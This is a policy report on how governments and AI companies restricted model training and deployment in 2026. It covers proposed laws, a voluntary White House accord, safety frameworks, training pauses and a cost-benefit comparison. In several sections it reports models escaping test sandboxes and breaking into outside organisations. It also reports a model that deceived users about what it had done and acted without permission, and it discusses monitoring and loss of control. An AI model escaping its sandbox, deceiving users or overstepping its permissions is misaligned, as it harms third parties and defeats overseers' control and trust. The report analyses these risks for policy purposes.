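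Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger could come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft therefore covers both misuse and accidents, but only at a scale far above any incident in 2026. It would also override some state laws.

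Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would combine similar ideas. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. The override matters for accidents because California's SB 53 already covers internal use. If a federal law covered only release and overrode SB 53, California would have less protection before release than it has now.

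Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's request

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. The companies would monitor their models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor would check that these controls worked, and a committee of the board would oversee everything.

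The accord covers more stages than most of the bills before Congress, and its clause about hacking clearly responds to that summer's accidents. But it is voluntary, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply while testing different things. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate federal policy, has given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The deadline adds some pressure but carries no legal penalty.

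Three weeks before the accord, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called for common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reporting. It also wanted the rules to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment and show that their safeguards work.

One of its requests is especially relevant to the accidents of 2026. A developer would have to promptly notify another organisation in writing if, during development or evaluation, a model got past that organisation's security without permission and materially accessed or changed protected systems or confidential information. This would have applied to the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took 30 days to report to Australia after discovering it. The victim could have closed the security gap and looked for damage sooner, though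 the rule would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose a specific limit. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists tests of alignment before deployment among the company's requests. Lehane's own text describes such a test, which OpenAI had introduced for its Astra model before wider internal use. Stanciuc also warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The rules OpenAI proposed would apply to a handful of rich laboratories and resemble what it says it already does.

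### Would American courts allow an approval rule?

Several of these proposals would require government approval before a company could release a model. Opponents could challenge that requirement under the First Amendment to the US Constitution as a limit on free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this objection to licences for training models, publishing their weights and providing access through a controlled service. It also considers a law that would make some AI research secret. Scher is one of the MIRI researchers who proposed the international halt, so he has reason to hope such laws survive, but the paper still finds serious obstacles to secrecy.

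Mark and Scher think the algorithms for training and running a model probably count as speech, because engineers write them in a form that other people read and discuss. In the 1990s, a court treated the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle as speech for this reason, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to object code, because people don't exchange them to discuss ideas. They conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The amendment probably does protect text that a person uses a model to write.

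Requiring secrecy about research would face the hardest legal test. Courts call a ban on publication a "prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. The research ban in the MIRI agreement would probably face this objection in the United States.

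A licence is easier to defend. Where it restricts speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government has to justify any refusal. Courts then apply a more lenient test to rules that don't target particular content than to rules that do. If a test checks whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon, a court might treat the rule as aimed at content and apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

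Under strict scrutiny, the government may find it easier to defend a rule against misuse than one against accidents. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could reason similarly about a model that helps people make biological weapons. They warn that some judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract. They wrote this in September 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 made escape from a test less hypothetical, though those incidents don't demonstrate a catastrophe.

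Conditions on training may avoid much of this problem. A requirement to keep a training cluster off the internet restricts what the computers connect to, regardless of what the model writes. Mark and Scher also say the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware, which should help a government that wants to limit computing power.

Any approval rule would still need a clear basis in a law passed by Congress, because under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let agencies claim powers of great economic or political importance without one. A president therefore probably couldn't create a licensing system by executive order. After Congress acted, the agency would have to write detailed rules, and Mark and Scher worry that the usual procedures are too slow for AI. An agency that spent two years developing a test for today's models could finish after companies had replaced those models.

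The table compares the main laws and proposals by the act that triggers their duties. "Before release" means accidents during training, testing or internal deployment.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Risks reached |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market; notification at 10²⁵ FLOP | Misuse and accidents; before release, mainly for models meant for the market |
| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public | Misuse and prohibited content |
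| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Catastrophic misuse and accidents, including internal use, under the company's own plan |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Those covered by the duties that the auditor checks |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Start of training, then use or release | Severe misuse and accidents, including before release |
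| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release | Misuse |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident outside testing, with a system offered to others | Harm after release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | Misuse, and accidents after release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal deployment or release, with possible limits on development | Misuse and accidents, including some before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary signature | Misuse and accidents at every stage, without legal force |

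## What did AI companies hold back in 2026, and for which risk?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly limited releases to prevent misuse and paused training to prevent accidents. But OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model that deceived users and overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic delayed training a new model partly to protect it from theft. Almost all public information about the reasons comes from the companies themselves.

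### What the companies had promised

Several leading developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

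The framework sets two levels for each ability. A model at the "High" level makes an existing way of causing severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" level creates a way of causing severe harm with no real precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

| Ability | What OpenAI requires at High | What OpenAI requires at Critical |
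|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

OpenAI's levels measure how dangerous an ability is, whoever causes the harm, so they do not assign misuse to deployment limits and accidents to training limits, though they may appear to. OpenAI considers both malicious users and misaligned models when it chooses safeguards. Its rules for Critical models have to work against malicious people both inside and outside the company. A halt at that level would therefore partly protect against the insiders and thieves whom deployment limits miss.

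In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI foresaw roughly the kind of accident that happened in 2026, but it tied the safeguard to a later stage. It warned in April 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring. The framework therefore calls for safeguards against misalignment at High, but only before large-scale internal deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was at High, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and that attack began in a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

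The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new version's attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which the previous version hardly mentioned. But it objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The central idea was that the company would not release a model it found too risky until it had suitable safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic dropped an original promise to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because the model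 might help novices make biological weapons, but it had not set out those warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change weakened a restriction on training, so it mattered most for accidents before release.

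OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower exception. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also begins with restrictions on release. The company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also applies this review to large-scale internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies, lists conditions for halting development among the common elements. So the frameworks covered training too, but OpenAI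 reserved its strictest rule for a level of ability that none of its models had reached when it wrote the rule.

### What they held back

The table sorts the main decisions of 2026 by what they restricted and by the risk that the company's explanation points to.

| Decision | Stage restricted | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases one model with two levels of safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Deployment | Misuse |
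| OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers | Deployment | Misuse |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Training | Accidents, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Training | Accidents |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | Training and testing | Accidents |
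| OpenAI suspends internal use of a model built for long tasks | Internal deployment | Accidents |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | Accidents |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Training | Theft and misalignment |
| Anthropic postpones the general release of some advanced models | Deployment | Unclear |

The first five fit the pairing fairly well and the last four do not.

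### Limited releases against misuse

Anthropic trained one model and released it as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ in their level of safeguards and in who gets access. This form of structured access lets a company restrict an ability without withholding the whole model or training a second one. On 9 November, Anthropic announced successors to both, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing the model two days later.

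OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak access programme, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. It limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The public therefore got the model less than four weeks after OpenAI first warned about it, but without the hacking abilities that had prompted the warning.

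Limiting access also blocks some legitimate uses, as Anderljung and Hazell would expect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limit would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, at a time when attacks using AI were increasing. OpenAI accepted this because a stranger could use the same ability to break in.

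Astra's safeguards address both misuse and accidents. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, which hinders misuse. It also trained the model to respect safety restrictions and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Those measures would help if an honest customer's agent started attacking someone by itself. Because a company can reduce both risks at once while preparing a release, it is hard to tell which risk a particular delay was meant to address.

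### Pauses in training against accidents

OpenAI began its pauses immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During that time, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and check its safeguards.

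The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use. This closes the gap that the attack exposed, since the old system covered some training but not all tests.

Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security the model needs. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of new, stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this partial pause as the slowdown the framework requires.

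Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those new requirements count as the missing standard. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still describing the update as future work. It seems to have worked out much of the standard after it had the model. That is better than having no standard, but the standard was meant to be ready before the dangerous ability and instead arrived at about the same time.

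Anthropic responded to accidents of its own after finding in July that its models had broken into three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it disclosed that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the setting in which a model practises tasks, including the tools and systems it can reach. Pausing only the riskier environments places a condition on training rather than limiting its scale, because the company can continue to train the same model on safer tasks.

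OpenAI paused a second time after the incident of 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. This time, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI, and training resumed on 1 October in an isolated environment where the models use a stored copy of the web.

The pauses were short, and other work continued during them. OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days after it announced the first pause. The pauses also came after accidents, so they could only prevent further ones. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI's default position is that reinforcement learning must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a developer should instead be able to guarantee, before it trains its models, that they won't interfere with other businesses or public systems, and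 that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the developer's problem.

thezvi only partly agrees. If the possible damage were small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and OpenAI did pay, he would accept some risk of it, as people do with other experiments. If the damage could be catastrophic, payment afterwards would be no answer. The accidents of 2026 belong to the first kind, as far as anyone knows. But the pauses were meant for the models that came next, and for those nobody can put a reliable ceiling on the damage.

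### Decisions that break the pairing

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, within weeks of its predecessor, but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, that the model had become more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

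Both problems are forms of misalignment, so OpenAI was limiting deployment to prevent accidents. The decision makes sense because releasing a model makes such accidents more common, and customers have a harder time noticing them when an agent hides what it has done.

Cancelling the release did little to reduce the risk of accidents inside the company. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model, the version from before the later training that shapes its behaviour, for further reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models. That may well fix the faults, but it also means more training runs, whose safety depends on the sandbox and the monitoring, not on whether the model is released. OpenAI told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused that month, so the two decisions were separate.

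Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. That makes the decision weaker evidence of what the company would do if a misaligned model were likely to sell well.

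Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also restricted internal use of a model built for long tasks. Employees had begun using it and found failures that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew their access while it wrote new tests (see the section on accidents). This limit fell between restricting training and restricting deployment in the usual sense, because staff could already give the model real work but nobody outside the company had it. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

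Anthropic's largest decision of the year addressed both misuse and accidents. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Limiting deployment can't prevent theft, so if a company can't yet protect a more capable model, the surest way to keep it from being stolen is to wait to train it.

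Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This suggests that the concern about theft was serious, though the figure doesn't show how many of the problems an attacker could have used. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety projects, and the company later moved more than 100 additional employees to such work.

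Unlike the earlier pauses, this delay was not, according to Amodei, a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. It also restricts pretraining, whereas the earlier pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning and tests. Smaller research projects continue, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

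Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, for instance, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Anthropic accepted the delay in November, although in February it had stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The weaker promise did not make the company less cautious on this occasion, but nobody outside it could have relied on that in advance.

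Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing it. The explanation for the postponed releases was that the models did not meet the standards Anthropic considered necessary for more capable systems. Those standards could concern misuse, misalignment or both, so we can't tell which risk these decisions addressed.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a limit on internal use, which comes after training but is separate from release to customers. When it trains a model that advances its abilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build more powerful ones, so that researchers can examine it first. A misaligned model that helps train its successor might pass on its faults or add new ones that are hard to find. Restricting customers' access would not prevent this. Amodei proposes that the law initially require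 a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's.

### How far can outsiders trust the reasons?

The companies chose what to disclose, when, and how to describe it, and they have reasons to present a delay as caution. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release in full also advertises how capable the model is, and a company that isn't ready to launch a product may prefer to cite safety. Embarrassing disclosures are probably more reliable than flattering ones. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by telling customers that its newest model was more deceptive than the last one.

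Outsiders have almost no way to judge some of these claims. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the November delay may be true, but no one, including Anthropic, noticed the company's earliest known break-in for about three months. OpenAI has said that its September pause had a real competitive cost, but has not given a figure. Axios also quotes OpenAI's belief that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which is based on the company's own tests after the attack.

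As a remedy, Amodei had proposed in September that every frontier company give independent evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and assess alignment in both finished models and training. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to NDTV Profit. Such evaluators could check whether a training pause covered the work the company said it did, but they would be less able to tell whether executives had ordered it for safety or for another reason.

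### From finished models to shared limits

In a September post reported by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been useful at the time, but had focused mainly on deploying completed models. He thought the rapid increase in abilities called for new tools for safe development and evaluation. OpenAI was therefore preparing safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expected to increase abilities significantly.

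"Mainly" is fair, because OpenAI's framework already had a rule for halting development. But the rule applied only at the Critical level, and the models that attacked Hugging Face caused harm before OpenAI had placed any model at that level. Altman was in effect conceding METR's January 2025 argument that companies had put too much of their effort into checks before public release. OpenAI's September guidelines for training have the opposite gap, since they leave out both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express notes.

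Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He expected rapid progress to continue, but more slowly when safety cases and monitoring needed time to catch up.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing two principles for the whole industry. They did so in the company's post on keeping people in control of the future. One principle is that developers should show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of ability thresholds. This would apply OpenAI's existing approach to its competitors as well. The section on training described how the company would measure the thresholds.

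Under the other principle, which is new, OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. In a passage that Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes, the company argues that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This risk is separate from misuse and misalignment. If that is right, conditions on training can't remove the danger, because a system could pass every test of its behaviour and still act in ways people couldn't follow or correct, so only a limit on how capable developers make their systems would help.

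Altman presented this as a high-level idea. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he expects monitoring and alignment to be the limits on progress in the near future, and the question of how much smarter AI should become to arise soon afterwards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that it asked other developers to make the same commitment.

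The argument for a shared rule is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and common standards would reduce that loss. OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. The exceptions in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks show how competitive pressure can weaken a promise. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI still wants many companies to compete, partly to keep power from concentrating in one organisation. A shared limit would also suit OpenAI commercially, since its rivals would have to slow down when it did. That is a reason to want someone else to set the limit, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

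According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people gives governments no specific role. It also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. One candidate for checking compliance is a standards body that, according to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027.

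Amodei wants a law instead. Companies would have to assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could then block the model's training, internal use or release. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure of ability as a step towards a common measure, so the main disagreement is over who decides. A developer that trained past the limit would break the law under Amodei's proposal, whereas under OpenAI's it would break an agreement with its competitors.

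## How should one choose when both risks are present?

When a model poses both risks, limiting its deployment and placing conditions on its training often makes more sense than doing either alone. If the expected harm from accidents is large enough, not training the model becomes the better choice. That expected harm is probably the most important number in the decision, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

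### What to ask about a particular model

It helps to ask first who would cause the harm. A deployment limit can stop a criminal who needs an account to use the model, but not an employee, a thief who has copied the weights, or the model itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces the two risks to different choices by developers. In his view, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them, while the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

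How early the harm could happen also matters, because a restriction can't prevent harm that happens before it takes effect. The flaw-finder could break into another firm's computer during training, as soon as it had tools and a poorly isolated network. A model that only translates text and never gets tools could hardly do anything comparable during training. Conditions on its training would add cost and very little safety, even if criminals later used it to write convincing scams in forty languages.

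Some harms can't be undone. A company can close an account it opened by mistake and tighten its vetting, but it can't recall stolen weights. A stolen model that seems harmless today could also become dangerous later. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that people find ways to get more out of an existing model without another expensive training run. Karnofsky therefore argues that training a model even slightly larger than the best existing ones adds to the risk.

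A restriction by one company or country achieves less if others will soon have the same ability, but it may also slow the others. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies trained less capable models, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. The paper does not measure this effect. If it is large, a country that pauses alone loses less than a month of its lead for each month it pauses.

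Finally, someone has to be able to measure the danger in time. A developer can test the finished model before release to prevent misuse by customers, but to prevent an accident during training, the developer needs a warning before the model has both a dangerous ability and the means to use it.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a company plans to train a stronger model for finding flaws. It expects that, without restrictions, the model would cause $100 million of damage through misuse and $40 million through accidents in a year. The company could offer the model only to vetted customers, or it could not train it that year. The costs in the table include what honest users would lose.

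| Restriction | Misuse prevented | Accidents prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 80% | 30% | $20 million |
| No training | 90% | 90% | $90 million |

Not training prevents less than 100% of each because some robbers would use an older model instead, and the company's engineers would still have accidents with older models. The value of each restriction is the damage it prevents minus its cost:

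vetted customers only: 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 20 = $72 million

no training: 0.9 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 − 90 = $36 million

With these numbers, the company should train the model and limit its customers. If the expected loss from accidents is A, in millions of dollars, the two choices are equally good when:

60 + 0.3A = 0.9A

This gives A = 100. Above $100 million of expected accidents, not training is better.

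As a third choice, the company could spend another $10 million to seal its test networks and monitor every run. Suppose this prevents half of the accidents that would still happen with vetted customers, so the two measures together prevent 65% of accidents. The next table shows the value of each choice, in millions of dollars, as the expected loss from accidents rises.

| Choice | Accidents: $40m | $100m | $200m | $400m |
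|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 72 | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| Vetted customers and conditions on training | 76 | 115 | 180 | 310 |
| No training | 36 | 90 | 180 | 360 |

The conditions double the switching point, from $100 million to $200 million. They are cheap here and only moderately effective, but they let the company keep most of the model's benefits at a level of risk that would otherwise justify giving up the model.

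The expected loss from misuse has little effect on this choice. Doubling it from $100 million lowers the switching point only from $200 million to $160 million, because every choice in the table prevents most of the misuse. Doubling the cost of not training has a much larger effect, raising the switching point to $560 million. So people who agree about the risks can still disagree about the restriction because they expect different benefits from the next model.

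The expected loss from accidents matters most because nobody knows it even roughly. Suppose nearly all of it comes from one possible disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 5,000 a year, the expected loss is $200 million, which is the switching point. At 1 in 50,000 it is $20 million and the company should clearly train the model, while at 1 in 500 it is $2 billion and the company clearly shouldn't. The accidents of 2026 did little damage, so they barely help in choosing between these probabilities. Someone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction would put the damage far above $1 trillion, so not training would be the better choice even at much lower probabilities.

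The result also changes if a rival releases a similar model halfway through the year, because each choice then prevents only half as much misuse. With $40 million in expected accident losses, vetting and conditions together are then worth $36 million, while not training costs $9 million more than it saves. A rule that also bound the rival would remove this problem, which is why supporters of training limits put so much effort into treaties and verification.

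### When better alignment makes misuse easier

So far, this report has treated the two losses as independent, but work to reduce one can increase the other. A robber can't carry out a long plan with a model that keeps pursuing aims of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment techniques, because these make a model predictable and useful. They mean future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, but they think a milder version of the conflict may already exist.

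The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to the robber, so only the training in harmlessness works against him. That training is easy to defeat, because users keep finding prompts that get round it and a small amount of further training can remove it.

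How easily someone can misuse these techniques depends on their access to the model. Anyone with an account can try clever prompts. Retraining the model requires the weights or a service that lets customers adjust it, and changing its internal activity directly generally requires the weights. A company's own engineers can do all three, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by a model's designers the most straightforward scenario. Even corrigibility, the safety goal of building a system that lets people correct it, could enable misuse, because the wrong people could correct it too.

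Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument implies that success in alignment weakens the case for stopping training and strengthens the case for limiting deployment, although they don't apply it to that choice themselves. Suppose that better alignment cuts the flaw-finder's expected accidents from $400 million to $40 million and raises expected misuse from $100 million to $150 million. Not training was the best choice before the improvement. Afterwards, it is worth only $81 million, while vetting and conditions are worth $116 million. The improvement is still well worth having, because it cuts total expected losses without any restriction from $500 million to $190 million, but most of the remaining losses come from misuse.

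The developer has to know that alignment has worked before it relaxes any restrictions, and good behaviour in tests is imperfect evidence of that. It would also need stricter controls on its staff, because a more obedient model is more useful to a dishonest engineer.

The conflict isn't inevitable. A model that weighed everyone's interests, not only its user's, would refuse to help the robber, at least until someone retrained it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or hostile inputs. Robustness makes the model harder to trick without making it easier to steer.

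They think social measures conflict even less often. Independent risk assessments, identity checks, clearer liability and less racing between developers can each reduce one risk without increasing the other. A government that is unsure which risk is larger could sensibly start with these. Releasing model weights is an exception because it lets more people misuse a model but also helps outside safety researchers and spreads power more widely.

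### Letting a test trigger the restriction

A government can choose restrictions model by model instead of fixing one in advance for all future models. Under a conditional policy, the government or the developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and restricts a model only if the ability appears before suitable safeguards exist. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way.

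Karnofsky favoured such policies in 2023 as a compromise. He would have wanted an immediate global pause if everyone had shared his view of the risk, but many people thought the danger was distant or manageable. They could still accept a pause that would begin only if a test showed they were wrong. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He nevertheless criticised one kind of rule that companies might find easy to accept, citing restrictions on deploying large language models but not on training them as an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation".

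Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a stronger claim in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought very good policies of this kind, backed by international regulation, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. One reader called the figure "wild", arguing that a pause of a few years won't solve alignment if it is extremely difficult. Christiano answered that in that case a very good policy would require a much longer pause. His estimate therefore depends on governments being willing to pause a huge industry for as long as the evidence warrants.

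The main technical objection is that the test may come after the dangerous training. Another reader suggested that critics ask whether it was safe to wait until a model's effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold before testing it again. Suppose a model passes a test at 1 unit of effective compute, acquires a dangerous ability at 1.5 units and faces its next test at 4. It has the ability for more than 80% of the training between the two tests. If it also has access to tools and its sandbox has a gap, it can cause an accident during that time.

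This delay matters much less for misuse by customers, because they have no access yet and a test at 4 units can still stop the release. So conditional policies are better at triggering deployment limits than training limits. A late test can even cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent, as several did in 2026.

Christiano worried more that people would fail to act on a warning than that they would miss it. OpenAI's failure to act on warnings before the attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, but the company was also slow to notice the Medicare break-in, so late detection is a problem too.

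A developer can test more often, or set the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous. A lower trigger gives more warning but also stops some harmless models. Another possible trigger is perplexity, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a temporary limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They warn that developers could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

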